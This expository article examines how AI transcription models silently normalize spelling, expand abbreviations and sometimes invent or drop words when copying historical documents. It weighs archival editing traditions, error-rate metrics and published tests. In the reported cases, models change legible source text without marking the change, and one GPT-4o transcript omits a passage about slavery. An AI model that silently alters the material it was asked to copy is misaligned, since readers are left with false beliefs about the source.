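# Silent Spelling Correction and Normalization by AI Models That Transcribe Documents

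## What a transcribing model does and what it changes

Archives, libraries and companies turn pictures of pages into text that a computer can search, and they increasingly give that work to AI models that take in an image and type out the words on it. These models often change the spelling as they go. They correct slips, modernize old forms and fill out shortened words, although nobody asked them to, and they leave no mark where they did so. Take an invented line from an old account book:

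> Tom Smyth recd the publick money on Firday and were gone by noon.

A faithful transcript repeats the line letter for letter. A silently normalized one might run:

> Tom Smith received the public money on Friday and was gone by noon.

Five words differ. "Friday" corrects a slip of the pen. "Public" modernizes a spelling that was ordinary in the eighteenth century. "Was" replaces a verb form common in northern English dialects, "Smith" replaces the writer's form of a surname with the more usual one, and "received" expands an abbreviation. These changes lose information, even though most readers would call the result an improvement. Tom Smyth and Tom Smith may be different men in the parish register, and someone who has only the second version cannot tell that the writer used dialect, or that anything has changed.

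Silent normalization means making a source's spelling, punctuation, capitals or word forms more standard without being asked to and without marking the change. The term does not cover modern spelling that a user asked for or a correction that an editor puts in brackets.

Real cases resemble the invented one. In *Error Patterns in Historical OCR*, Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues (2026) ran a general-purpose model from the Qwen family on English books from the eighteenth century onward. The model changed "Antient history" to "Ancient history" and "imploy their thoughts" to "employ their thoughts". In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) found the same behavior with typewritten reports from the Uruguayan dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The corrections there were also inconsistent, with one model correcting the misspelling *avejas* but leaving *permamentes* unchanged.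 A surviving error in a transcript is therefore not evidence that the rest of the spelling is the writer's own.

### What does not count

Several other faults can look similar on the page. If a system outputs "c" for a printed "e", it has misread a letter, and the result is as likely to be nonsense as a word. If it adds a name to a list, as some models did with the Uruguayan papers, it has invented text. Gardella and colleagues also found models replacing one person's or country's name with another where the print was clear. Vesalainen and colleagues give a milder example, "merely enforced" for "rigorously enforced". These substitutions don't move the text towards any standard.

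A guess at an illegible word is different again, because the image does not determine what the writer wrote. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) make this distinction. Earlier researchers had blurred or covered parts of a document to see whether a model would fill the gap. Lee and colleagues instead altered the letters of ordinary web text and rendered it in sharp print, so that "prbolem" was as legible as any other word and a model that output "problem" had overridden clear evidence in the image.

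Silent normalization therefore requires a legible source and an output that changes it toward a standard form. One such change may not be normalization, since a system might drop the "k" of "publick" by misreading the word. The same tendency across many words is stronger evidence, because misreadings would not consistently produce standard spellings. Changes that follow typographic convention are harder to classify. Splitting the joined letter in "Cæsar" to give "Caesar" normalizes the spelling in a sense, but systems with hardly any knowledge of language do it too.

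### From page image to text

Traditional OCR (optical character recognition) works upward from shapes. The usual example is Tesseract, an engine that Hewlett-Packard developed between 1984 and 1994 and released as open source in 2005. Smith, in *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine*, sets out the original procedure:

1. The program traces the outlines of the dark shapes on the page, gathers them into lines and splits the lines into words at the spaces.
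2. Within a word it cuts apart letters that touch and tries out ways of joining the fragments of broken ones.
3. It compares small pieces of each outline with stored letter prototypes and scores how far each candidate letter lies from the shape on the page.
4. For each way of dividing up the word, it takes the best candidate of several sorts, among them a dictionary word, a number and the plain string of best-matching letters. It multiplies each candidate's distance score by a constant for its sort and keeps the lowest.

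The engine uses language information only at the last step. It may then choose a dictionary word when two readings fit the shapes about equally well, but it should keep "Firday" in clear print because all six letters match their shapes. *Using Tesseract*, a user guide hosted at San Diego State University, describes the word lists as hints and warns against weighting them too heavily, since the engine will then change real words that are missing from the dictionary into words that are in it. Traditional OCR therefore has a weak language model, which a user can strengthen, so Lee and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that it has none to override the visual evidence.

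Newer recognizers of this family replace the stored prototypes with a neural network that reads along the line. *Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these recognizers with five newer models on printed books in Ancient Greek and Arabic. It points out that the recognition task still tightly constrains the recognizers' alphabet and output length.

The newer models are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and generate text. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists the three parts of a typical VLM: a vision encoder, a small connecting network and a large language model. The encoder turns patches of the page image into lists of numbers, called vectors. The connecting network compresses each two-by-two block of vectors into one "visual token", in the same format that the language model uses for pieces of words. According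 to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), in the preceding Qwen generation the image vectors go into the language model's context as if they were more words.

From there the model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. In symbols, with t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the transcript:

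P(transcript | image, prompt) = P(t₁ | image, prompt) × P(t₂ | image, prompt, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | image, prompt, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Every choice in this procedure depends on the image, the prompt and the words already generated, and no step matches a letter to a shape. Suppose a page clearly reads "the publick money on Firday", and the model has transcribed everything up to the last word. The shapes on the page favour "Firday" over "Friday" by, say, 100 to 1, while everything the model has learned about English favours "Friday" by 1,000 to 1. Together, these odds favour "Friday" by 10 to 1, so the model corrects the spelling. If the image had favoured "Firday" by 100,000 to 1, the model would have kept the misspelling. The numbers are invented, and a VLM does not keep the two sets of odds separate, but the arithmetic shows how a model can correct a word that any human could read.

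A language prior is a model's expectation of which words are likely, before or apart from what the image shows. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) reports its typical symptom, which is that models read meaningful words accurately but fail when meaningless strings replace them. In *LinguDistill* (2026), a model whose training had strengthened its language abilities read the displayed letters "PEAEC" as "peace".

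Most general-purpose VLMs have also gone through instruction tuning, which trains them further to follow requests and give answers that people rate as helpful. People may well rate a tidy, correctly spelled page as helpful.

The two families overlap somewhat. TrOCR, the dedicated OCR model that Vesalainen and colleagues compared with Qwen, also generates its text in sequence, but its training penalizes every wrong character. Some VLMs only transcribe. *LightOnOCR* (2026) presents a small one whose behaviour is fixed in training. It runs without a prompt, so users cannot tell it not to correct the spelling.

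Generating text freely causes errors that traditional OCR avoids. In the Greek and Arabic tests, only the VLMs repeated text endlessly, emitted stray formatting code or inserted Latin letters into Arabic lines. It also has a large benefit, because a model can use context to read a word that it couldn't identify from the letter shapes alone. On the Uruguayan papers, which survive as harsh black-and-white scans of microfilm, the best VLM got 1.72% of characters wrong on the median page, compared with 5.74% for the best traditional system.

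### What the error rates register

Those percentages are character error rates. The character error rate (CER) counts the insertions (i), deletions (d) and substitutions (s) that separate the output from a reference transcript and divides them by the reference's length in characters (n). OCR-D, a German initiative for the OCR of historical print, gives the formula:

CER = (i + s + d) / n

The rate can pass 100% if a system adds enough text of its own. The word error rate (WER) applies the same formula to whole words.

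The account-book line has 65 characters, counting spaces and the full stop, and 13 words. With the faithful transcript as reference, the normalized version has five wrong words, a WER of 5/13 or 38%. The character edits come to 11, a CER of 17%. Both figures look alarming, but only because the line is so short and so full of irregular forms. The English test pages that Lee and colleagues built average 3,531 characters and 599 words. If the line stood on such a page, and the model copied everything else correctly, the same changes would nearly vanish:

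| Change | Character edits | CER on the line alone | CER on a full page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth → Smith | 1 | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| recd → received | 4 | 6.2% | 0.11% |
| publick → public | 1 | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| Firday → Friday | 2 | 3.1% | 0.06% |
| were → was | 3 | 4.6% | 0.08% |
| All five | 11 | 16.9% | 0.31% |

The corrected typo adds 0.06 of a percentage point to the page's CER and 0.17 of a point to its WER. A system that kept all five forms but misread a dozen letters elsewhere would have a CER of 0.34% and would rank lower. Neither rate distinguishes errors that correct the source's spelling from errors that garble it. Changing "Firday" to "Firdav" counts as one character edit and changing it to "Friday" counts as two, but each counts as one wrong word in the WER.

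Something close to this happened when Vesalainen and colleagues compared Qwen and TrOCR. They trained both models on transcripts that kept the old spelling, then tested them on about 10,000 lines. Qwen was clearly the better transcriber by the usual measure, with a CER of 0.60% against TrOCR's 1.05%. But Qwen also produced "Ancient" and "employ", whereas TrOCR's normalizing went little beyond splitting joined letters. The two models normalized at similar overall rates once the researchers excluded the long s, an old letter form that resembles an f, so the examples show a difference in the kind of change, not the amount. The researchers argue that an editor who knows what to look for may still do better with Qwen, which makes fewer errors.

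Some evaluators remove part of the evidence of silent correction before they count errors. In a 2026 evaluation, the organizers of HIPE-eval, which runs competitions on processing historical documents, computed normalized scores after putting both the model's transcription and the reference text into lower case and replacing punctuation with spaces. A model that had corrected every capital and comma would lose nothing in those scores. There is a reason for scoring this way. *CER?*, a note from the archive project Rechtsprechung im Ostseeraum in Greifswald, points out that a missing comma or a "u" for a "v" counts as a full error, though it hinders neither a reader nor a search engine. The note advises looking at the text as well as the error rate.

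### Where the two views part

On one view, a transcript must keep the source's spelling, because people will cite and search it without going back to the image and need to know what the writer wrote. Gardella and colleagues hold that a text with a few visible recognition errors may serve an archive better than one with silent corrections. A garbled word at least prompts the reader to check the scan.

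The other view is that readers often need a normalized text. *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models* (2025) reports, citing a linguistic atlas, that medieval English scribes alone left more than 500 recorded forms of "through", and no reader would search for every one. People who hold this view don't have to defend silent normalization, since they can ask for a text labeled as normalized or for normalized and unnormalized versions side by side.

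Much of the disagreement about the models is over facts. If silent changes are rare and spread evenly, an archive might accept them in exchange for fewer misreadings. If they fall mostly on children, learners or dialect speakers, a low average rate is of little use to anyone studying those writers. If a verbatim instruction, a prompt telling the model to copy the text exactly and correct nothing, works, each user could choose whether to have spelling corrected. The remedy also depends on the cause. Different training or a better prompt might prevent changes that come from training models to be helpful, but changes that come from the language prior arise from the same predictions that let a model read a faded word.

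## The case for keeping the source's spelling

A historian who searches ten thousand transcribed letters for a word will quote from the results and open only a few of the scans. The case for literal spelling starts with what the historian may conclude about an original they have not seen.

Huitfeldt and Sperberg-McQueen define transcription formally in *What is Transcription?*, a conference paper whose full version appeared in 2008. A mark is a visible feature, such as a line of ink. It becomes a token when a reader takes it as an instance of a type, such as the letter A. In the simplest case, one document transcribes another if both contain the same sequence of types. The exact shape of each letter doesn't matter. When an editor regularizes the spelling, the words have to match rather than the letters. "Publick" and "public" are different sequences of letters but the same word. By this test,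 some of the changes in the account-book line go further than others. "Public" preserves the writer's word, but "was" for "were" preserves only the verb "to be", and a test that accepted any form of that verb would also accept "am".

Readers need to know which unit applies, and *Transcriptional implicature* (Sperberg-McQueen, Huitfeldt and Marcoux, 2026) argues that they fill this in by default. The paper borrows philosopher H. P. Grice's account of what people in a conversation take for granted until someone cancels the assumption. Readers of a transcript take for granted that it contains everything in the source and nothing else, and that each item matches its counterpart. An edition can cancel any of these assumptions by announcing an exception. The editors of William Penn's papers, one of the paper's two examples, announce that they keep misspellings and slips of the pen, put their own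 additions in square brackets and expand contractions that carry a tilde.

When a model changes "publick" to "public" without marking the change, readers assume by default that the writer wrote "public". That leaves them with a false belief about the document, which is worse than missing a detail. Readers can also draw conclusions from what a transcript leaves out. In the 2017 conference paper *Transcriptional Implicature*, Huitfeldt and Sperberg-McQueen imagine a student who sees some dots beside the first line of Herman Melville's handwritten notes on Shakespeare and wonders whether they mean anything. The edition's stated rules allow for no omissions and its text has no dots, so the student can infer that the editors did not read them as writing.

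### From diplomatic to normalized

Editors can choose from several kinds of transcript, and the diplomatic edition is at the literal end of the range. Pierazzo (2011), in *A Rationale of Digital Documentary Editions*, gives its classic definition as a transcription that reproduces as many characteristics of the document as the characters of modern print allow, including line breaks, abbreviations and distinct letter shapes.

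Robinson and Solopova (1993), in *Guidelines for Transcription of the Manuscripts of the Wife of Bath's Prologue*, name four levels. A graphic transcription records every mark and space, which in practice takes a drawing or a photograph. A graphetic one distinguishes the forms of a letter, such as the long ſ and the round s. A graphemic one keeps the writer's spelling letter by letter but ignores variant shapes, and a regularized one brings the spelling to a standard. Robinson and Solopova chose the graphemic level for the *Canterbury Tales*. Many other editors work at a level called semi-diplomatic, which keeps the spelling but expands the abbreviations. Here is an invented line, in the manner of an early seventeenth-century letter, at each level that a keyboard can reach:

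| Level | The line |
|---|---|
| Diplomatic (graphetic) | I haue ſent yᵉ monie wᶜʰ you lent vnto my ſonne Iohn |
| Graphemic | I haue sent yᵉ monie wᶜʰ you lent vnto my sonne Iohn |
| Semi-diplomatic | I haue sent *th*e monie w*hi*ch you lent vnto my sonne Iohn |
| Normalized (regularized) | I have sent the money which you lent unto my son John. |

The italics mark letters that the editor supplied. The "y" of "yᵉ" stands for an old letter with the sound "th".

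Some differences between these lines are less serious than they look. Writers of the period treated u and v as two shapes of one letter, and i and j likewise. As Sperberg-McQueen and colleagues point out, an editor who prints "have" for "haue" may just be using a different set of letters. That defence doesn't apply to "money" for "monie", where the editor has replaced one spelling with another.

Ex scriptore (2018), an Oxford series of online semi-diplomatic transcriptions, requires its transcribers to keep the manuscript's spelling but follow modern usage for capitals and word division. They expand abbreviations silently, using the writer's own spelling if the word is written out elsewhere in the manuscript. For example, "wᶜʰ" becomes "whiche" if the writer spelled it that way in another line. Transcribers may add rules if they apply them throughout and explain them at the beginning of the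 text. So even editors who insist on the source's spelling accept some unmarked changes, as long as the reader can look up the rule.

### Tanselle and silent emendation

An emendation is an editor's correction of the source text. *A Guide to Documentary Editing* (Kline, 1998) defines silent emendations as changes that the editor does not list or mark individually, though the edition may acknowledge them as a group.

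The best-known attack on silent normalization is the bibliographer G. Thomas Tanselle's 1978 essay *The Editing of Historical Documents*. It mainly criticized the large editions of American statesmen's papers, beginning with Julian Boyd's edition of Thomas Jefferson in 1950. Their editors mostly kept the spelling but silently tidied capitals, punctuation and abbreviations. Jefferson habitually began sentences with a small letter, for instance, and Boyd's edition supplied the capitals. Tanselle argued that a novelist who sends a manuscript to the press expects a printer to regularize it, but a private letter or diary never goes through that process, so its irregularities are part of the document. Partial tidying also leaves readers unsure which commas are the writer's. Pierazzo quotes Tanselle's rule, which is to reproduce "as many of the characteristics of the document as he can", including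 the writer's errors. In 1999 Tanselle and David Vander Meulen went further and argued that a deliberate program of alteration was incompatible with transcription.

Historical editors resisted Tanselle's argument. Reingold (1983), in *Reflections of an Unrepentant Editor*, complained that deriding Boyd had become fashionable and predicted that people would enjoy the Jefferson volumes "long after we are all beyond caring for footnotes". Boyd's defenders had a fair point, since the edition opened with an account of its method that included the rule for supplying capitals. A model's transcript normally comes with no such account, so that defence isn't available and Tanselle's argument applies more strongly to the transcript than to Boyd's edition.

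### Keeping both versions

Digital text has made part of this quarrel unnecessary, because an editor no longer has to pick one version to print. The Text Encoding Initiative (TEI) is a consortium that maintains the standard most scholarly editors use for marking up texts. Its guidelines provide an element named "choice", which the TEI's reference page defines as grouping "alternative encodings for the same point in a text". Inside it go pairs of readings. Three of the account-book words show the three usual pairs:

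| Pair of elements | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| orig and reg | original form: publick | regularized form: public |
| sic and corr | apparent error: Firday | correction: Friday |
| abbr and expan | abbreviation: recd | expansion: received |

The encoded form of "publick" looks like this:

```xml
<choice><orig>publick</orig><reg>public</reg></choice>
```

When a transcription records both spellings, a program can display either one and a search engine can index both, so a reader looking for "public" and a linguist counting "publick" can both find the line. FromThePage, which makes software that archives use for volunteer transcription, approved of the principle in a blog post because it leaves the choice of version to the reader or printer, but called the mechanism "pretty hokey".

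The encoder has to decide which pair of tags fits. The TEI's example from *Gulliver's Travels* needs two pairs in one sentence. Swift's text allows Gulliver enough food for 1724 Lilliputians, and the encoding offers 1728 as a correction, because Gulliver is twelve times their height and 12 × 12 × 12 is 1728. The sentence also contains "favour", which is not a mistake, so the TEI explains that an encoder who wants the American "favor" uses "orig" and "reg". *Regularizing the Text*, a set of rules for one encoding project, makes the same distinction. It uses "sic" for a wrong word, such as "whether" in "nice whether last week", and "orig" for a spelling that was correct but has become obsolete.

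The account book's "were gone by noon" is harder to classify. Tagging "were" as "sic" treats the writer's dialect as a mistake, while tagging it as "orig" treats it as a legitimate form. Other scholars can see either tag and disagree with it, but if a model simply outputs "was", they can't tell from the transcription that anything was changed.

A transcription that marks expanded abbreviations can still lose evidence if it omits the scribe's signs. Dase and Bitner, who both transcribed for the *Canterbury Tales* project, compare its practice with that of an electronic archive of *Piers Plowman*. For a heavily abbreviated word such as the Latin *propter*, the *Piers Plowman* archive marks the letters its editors supplied but omits the scribe's abbreviation signs. Readers can see that an editor expanded the word, but they can't check the expansion. The *Canterbury Tales* project records the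 signs as well.

### What spelling is evidence of

Keeping the old spelling is worth the trouble because historians and linguists use it to learn things beyond what the words mean.

Spelling helps to show when and where a text was written. English printers gave up the old placing of u and v, as in "haue" and "vpon", around the 1630s, and "publick" lost its k around 1800. Before English had a standard spelling, scribes used local forms, and linguists have worked out where medieval manuscripts came from by comparing their spellings of common words with those in documents of known origin. Novelists have also used spelling deliberately to show a character's region and class. *An Introduction to TEI simplePrint* (Burnard, Mueller and colleagues, 2017) takes its sample text from the last chapter of *Jane Eyre*, where a servant remarks of Jane that "she's noan faàl, and varry good-natured". Changing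 "varry" to "very" would remove a little of what marks the speaker's region and class.

People who spell by ear leave evidence of pronunciation. An eighteenth-century "sarvant" suggests that the writer pronounced the word with the vowel British speakers still use in "clerk". How far a writer departs from standard spelling also gives some idea of their schooling, and teachers read pupils' errors for a related purpose.

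Spelling habits can even identify individuals. Two of the typesetters of Shakespeare's 1623 First Folio spelled common words differently. One preferred "doe", "goe" and "here", and the other preferred "do", "go" and "heere". Scholars used these spellings to work out who had set which pages. In the manuscript play *Sir Thomas More*, three pages that many scholars attribute to Shakespeare contain the very rare spelling "scilens" for "silence". The 1600 edition of *Henry IV, Part 2* uses the same spelling for the name of Justice Silence. This is only one piece of the evidence that Shakespeare wrote the three pages, but a transcript that read "silence" would have hidden it.

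Linguists themselves have not always preserved such evidence. According to *Orthographic annotation of Middle English Corpora*, normalization had been out of fashion for almost eighty years when people building text collections for computers took it up again. Recording every variant took too long, and they lacked a set of tags that could describe all the variation. These reasons were practical and don't imply that the variants were uninformative.

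A single letter in a name can decide which creditor gets paid. A Kansas dealer, Pankratz Implement, sold a tractor on credit to Rodger House and registered its claim on the machine under "Roger House". A bank later took security over House's property too. In 2006 the Supreme Court of Kansas put the bank's claim first, because a search under the correct name would not have turned up the dealer's notice. If a model transcribing those records had made the two spellings agree, it would have removed the discrepancy that decided the case. Courts sometimes treat two spellings as the same name when they sound alike, but a model should leave that decision to the court.

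The files of a police state raise the same problem. Relatives and investigators looking for someone who disappeared may need every spelling of the name that officers typed, and they need to know which files contain each one. An odd misspelling that appears in two reports may show that one typist copied from the other, so the reports are not independent evidence. The Uruguayan papers that Gardella and colleagues used are such records. Correcting a name in them might make one search easier but remove evidence that two documents are connected.

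### What archives ask of volunteers

Archives have long relied on volunteers to transcribe what their staff cannot get to, and usually ask them to copy the text as written. The Newberry Library in Chicago, whose *Newberry Transcribe* offers more than 122,000 searchable pages, tells volunteers to "Type what you see". In one transcript from November 2026, a volunteer copying a colonial letter kept "beleive", "wch" and "Febry", and typed that the account books "will be shoot up" by a certain date. The writer evidently meant "shut up". "Shoot" might reflect a pronunciation or a slip of the pen, or the volunteer might have misread the word, but a later reader can check the image and decide. Where the volunteer couldn't read a word, they typed a question mark in brackets.

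Scholarly projects write longer rules. Under the Kit Marlowe Project's *Rules for transcribing early modern texts*, transcribers should reproduce every feature of the original as precisely as possible, with listed exceptions such as removing the extra spaces that early printers left before punctuation.

FromThePage's *Is That Transcription Really Human?* (2025) answers a genealogist who asked whether volunteers might use AI. The company holds that human and machine transcripts are "fundamentally different". It says humans in most projects copy letter for letter, read handwriting accurately and admit when they can't make out a word, whereas large language models often silently regularize irregular words and fill gaps with something plausible. The post offers no measurements, and it also credits older handwriting recognition systems with verbatim spelling, so the difference isn't simply between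 humans and machines. When those older systems fail, they produce gibberish that is easy to recognize. The important distinction is therefore the one Gardella and colleagues drew between visible errors and silent corrections. It has little to do with whether a human did the typing, because a volunteer who tidies spelling out of habit creates the same problem as a model.

In an earlier test, described in *Can Multi-Modal LLMs Transcribe Historic Documents?* (2024), the company's Ben Brumfield used a heavily revised draft from Virginia's revolutionary conventions, which accuses the royal governor, Lord Dunmore, of planning to "Emancipate our Slaves". An older recognition system turned this phrase into "Emaneepate oellaves", which would at least make a proofreader stop. GPT-4o, then a new model, produced a much more readable text that didn't mention Dunmore, slavery or emancipation. It also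 lost a revision in which the drafter had started to write "his Majesty's" and changed it to "the King's". These errors are mostly omissions rather than normalizations, and one page transcribed by a 2024 model is weak evidence of how accurate current models are. But the page does illustrate why Brumfield calls plausibility "treacherous", since nothing in the output would have prompted a historian to check the scan.

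Volunteers increasingly correct machine drafts instead of typing from scratch. Prokop (2026), in *How to run a volunteer transcription project*, a guide from the makers of the recognition platform Transkribus, describes a British project in which more than 2,500 volunteers are transcribing about 25,000 wills. The project's first model, trained on some 30 pages, had a character error rate of around 11%, and retraining on lines that volunteers had corrected brought this below 4%. Prokop argues that even someone who couldn't read a seventeenth-century hand unaided can spot a wrong letter in a draft. That is plausible for an obvious error such as "oellaves", but much less so for a modernized spelling such as "public", because the volunteer would have to compare every correct-looking word with the image. FromThePage warns that checking a language model's text is "fiendishly difficult". Any modernized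 spelling the volunteers missed would then enter the training data for the next model.

### If every transcription alters the page

The main objection to keeping the source's spelling comes from textual scholars themselves, who point out that no transcription reproduces a page. Caton, in *Lost in Transcription*, treats it as a commonplace that every representation loses something, so whether one is adequate always depends on circumstances. Robinson and Solopova called transcription a series of translations from the signs of the manuscript into those of the computer, and said that their transcripts were best judged by their usefulness to others. Burnard and colleagues found the problem even in a printed novel. Their edition of the *Jane Eyre* passage rejoins words that the printer had split at the end of a line, including "honeymoon", so readers cannot tell from their text whether Brontë wanted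 "honey-moon" there. On this view, everyone alters the source, and a model that drops a k is only doing a little more of what editors have always done.

Pierazzo makes this argument most strongly. Editors choose which of the unlimited facts about a page to record, and that choice is itself an interpretation. Two scholars who follow the same rules will probably produce different transcripts, and they can document only some of the alterations they make. A transcript that left nothing out would be as useless as the map in Lewis Carroll's story that was as large as the country. Pierazzo recommends that editors decide on each feature of a document separately, based on the edition's purpose, its readers, the nature of the document, the technology and the cost.

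This is a sound objection to the strict position of Tanselle and Vander Meulen, but a much weaker defense of the models. In a passage from a 2008 paper that Pierazzo quotes, Huitfeldt and Sperberg-McQueen describe transcription as largely "a systematic program of selective alteration", and silent normalization by a model is not systematic. Pierazzo gives up on objectivity but asks for informed, documented interpretation instead. Human editors fall short of that too. The editors of the Penn papers often had to guess whether a seventeenth-century c, k, p, s or w was a capital, but they tell their readers so, and a reader who cares about capitals knows to check those letters.

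A stated rule also lets readers infer which spellings the source could have had. If an edition declares that it drops the k from words like "publick", a reader who sees "public" knows that the source had either "public" or "publick". Readers can't make that inference when a model corrects *avejas* but leaves *permamentes*. This argument is not an objection to normalized texts that declare their rules.

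Changing spellings inconsistently can damage research more than changing them all. Suppose the writers in a collection of letters spell "public" as "publick" half the time, in both the 1760s and the 1780s. A model modernizes 60% of the "publick" spellings in the earlier letters but only 20% in the later ones, perhaps because the later handwriting is clearer. The transcripts will show "publick" 20% of the time in the 1760s and 40% in the 1780s, and a historian who counts the spellings will wrongly report that the old one became twice as common. If the model had modernized every instance, the historian would have found no "publick" and would have known to go back to the images.

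## The case for a normalized text

Most people who open a transcript want to know what the document was about, and the writer's spelling can get in their way, although a historian who counts old spellings needs to see them. In *Modern vs Diplomatic Transcripts for Historical Handwritten Text Recognition*, Romero, Toselli and colleagues (2019) say that often only experts can understand a diplomatic transcript. Their documents, records of Spanish naval commerce from the fifteenth to the nineteenth century, are full of tangled abbreviations and outdated word forms, so they trained recognition models to produce modern spelling with the abbreviations written out. If an archive transcribes its papers to open them to the public, transcripts the public can't read do little to serve that purpose.

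Old spelling also makes documents harder to search. Someone looking for moose in the papers of the North American fur trade will type "moose", and an exact search will miss a page where the writer spelled it "Mooss". Searching for every variant is impractical with medieval English. The linguistic atlas mentioned earlier has 64 forms of "she", in addition to its many forms of "through", according to *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models*.

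Software for language analysis has a similar problem. A lemmatizer, for instance, assigns each word its dictionary form so that a researcher can count "go" and "went" together. Most lemmatizers were trained on modern-style editions. In *Pre-Editorial Normalization for Automatically Transcribed Medieval Manuscripts in Old French and Latin*, Clérice, Bawden and colleagues (2026) ran an existing set of programs on a medieval French saint's life. The programs gave the wrong dictionary form for "uie", an old spelling of *vie* ("life"), 66% of the time. In most of these errors, they kept the "u" and treated "uie" as a separate word.

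Respected editions have long normalized to meet such needs. Boyd's edition of Jefferson does so mildly. Fred Jehle went much further with Cervantes, publishing the works in 2001 in both old and modern spelling, as the title states. In the modern version, "ceuada" (barley) becomes "cebada", "dexa" becomes "deja", and the name of Don Quixote's horse changes from Rozinante to Rocinante. More than a fifth of the words in the old-spelling *Don Quixote* differ from the modern standard, so an untrained reader would have trouble every line or two.

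### Strict and modified error rates

If people often want normalized text, it seems odd to count every normalization as a mistake. Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, has argued this most fully for capitals and punctuation. In *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI's Oldest Problems?*, Humphries (2025) points out that English writers of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries had no fixed standard for either, and that their marks are often ambiguous. A large "s" may or may not be a capital, and a short stroke may be a comma or a full stop. The word error rate still counts a word as wrong if the model interprets such a mark differently from the person who made the reference transcript.

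Humphries and Lianne Leddy therefore report two sets of figures. Their strict rates count every difference from the reference. Their modified rates leave some differences out, and the list of exclusions has changed over time. When Humphries, Leddy and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Archives*, introduced the distinction, the modified rates ignored capitals and punctuation but also forgave a model for correcting a historical spelling, as in "employed" for "employ'd". By 2026 Humphries described them as leaving out only capitals and punctuation. The difference matters a good deal for silent normalization. Suppose a trader wrote "Sold 3 Mooss Skins; paid in Rum" and a model typed "Sold 3 Moose skins, paid in rum":

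| Measure | Words counted as wrong | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Moose / skins, / rum | 3 of 7 (43%) |
| Modified, as described in 2026 | Moose | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| Modified, as defined in 2024 | none | 0 of 7 (0%) |

Under the 2024 definition, a model could modernize every misspelled word in a letter and still get a perfect modified score. The best model that year had a strict word error rate of 15.9% and a modified word error rate of 8.9%, but these results are now only of historical interest.

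The test that drew wide attention came in November 2025, in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* (Humphries, 2025). Humphries ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which Google has since withdrawn, ten times on 50 handwritten English documents totalling about 10,000 words, with a prompt to keep the writer's spelling errors, capitals and punctuation. The strict error rates were 1.67% for characters and 4.42% for words. The modified rates, which here also left out illegible passages and inconsistent formatting, were 0.69% and 1.33%. Humphries found no invented passages and puts the model's success in avoiding modernized forms at 99%.

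The argument from ambiguity is a good one, but it doesn't justify everything the modified rate leaves out. The rate excludes every changed capital and comma, even where the page is clear. In Humphries's own analysis, 61% of Gemini's errors replaced what was on the page with something more probable, as the model standardized capitals, punctuation and spelling. So the modified rate probably excludes a good deal of silent normalization as well as the ambiguous marks.

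A follow-up, *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* (Humphries, 2026), starts from 139 errors in Gemini's transcripts that involved more than capitals or punctuation. Two other models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, transcribed the same pages, and a person checked the image wherever either of them disagreed with the first transcript. There were 374 such places, about 4% of the text, and they contained 106 of the 139 errors. Correcting these errors lowered the modified word error rate to 0.33%. The strict rate fell only to 3.53%, so about 320 words in 10,000 still differed from the reference in capitals or punctuation.

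The comparison missed the other 33 errors because all three models had made the same mistake. About a third of them were modernized or corrected spellings, including "Moose" for "Mooss". Another third concerned page numbers and damaged words, where the dispute was mostly over how to mark illegible text, and the rest were misread figures and small insertions or omissions. Comparing models is an easy and effective way to find misreadings, but it can't find a correction that every model makes. Eleven or so modernized words in 10,000 is few, but most words in any document have nothing to modernize, so the share among misspelled words must be higher.

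Humphries argues that archives should use normalized transcripts to make collections searchable, but that historians preparing a critical edition can treat them as a starting point at most.

### Chagué's criticism

Alix Chagué, who works on automatic transcription, objected to the enthusiasm that greeted Gemini 3. *A Perfect Job is the New Very Good Job* (Chagué, 2025) criticizes a post by another historian, Dan Cohen, published on the same day as Humphries's. Chagué mentions Humphries's post as part of the same wave but had not yet read it, so the criticisms of Cohen's post apply to Humphries's only where they fit.

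Cohen had declared handwriting recognition solved after trying three documents. Chagué replies that all three were early nineteenth-century English letters by people with published biographies or correspondence, and that Gemini might have been trained on the letters or descriptions of them. One letter is by the mathematician George Boole, and the archive that holds it describes the letter's contents online. Cohen's newsletter, *Humane Ingenuity*, said the best earlier systems got barely 80% of words right. Chagué transcribed Boole's pages to check, and found that Transkribus had got about 88% of the words and 95% of the characters right. Gemini's supposedly perfect transcripts also contained errors. In one letter, it wrongly marked the word "transmitted" as crossed out and added a note explaining why the writer had probably deleted it.

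The complaint about narrow samples also applies to Humphries's tests. Humphries and colleagues drew their documents mainly from the fur trade between 1761 and 1827, and Humphries warns that results may differ elsewhere. The complaint about training data applies less, because the team chose papers that, as far as they knew, nobody had put online. They have also kept the collection private to keep it out of future training data. This is sensible, but it prevents anyone else from checking the reference transcripts or deciding which capitals were ambiguous. Chagué's charge of overlooked errors hardly applies, because the tests compared every word with a proofread transcript.

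One example from the critic, Chagué, supports Humphries's case. Chagué makes up a sentence in which about half the words contain a misspelling, such as "digtial" or "beeen", and observes that anyone can still read it. A word error rate is therefore a poor measure of how readable a text is.

### Normalizing in a separate step

Readers who want modern spelling can get it after transcription. A recognition model can first copy the page literally, and a second program can then normalize the copy. Keeping both texts serves people who want a literal record as well as those who want a readable text.

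Language researchers had worked on the second step long before anyone asked a VLM to read a manuscript. They usually treat it as translation from old spelling into new. Given an old-spelling sentence x, the program looks for the modern sentence y that is most probable:

ŷ = argmax P(y | x), taken over all possible y

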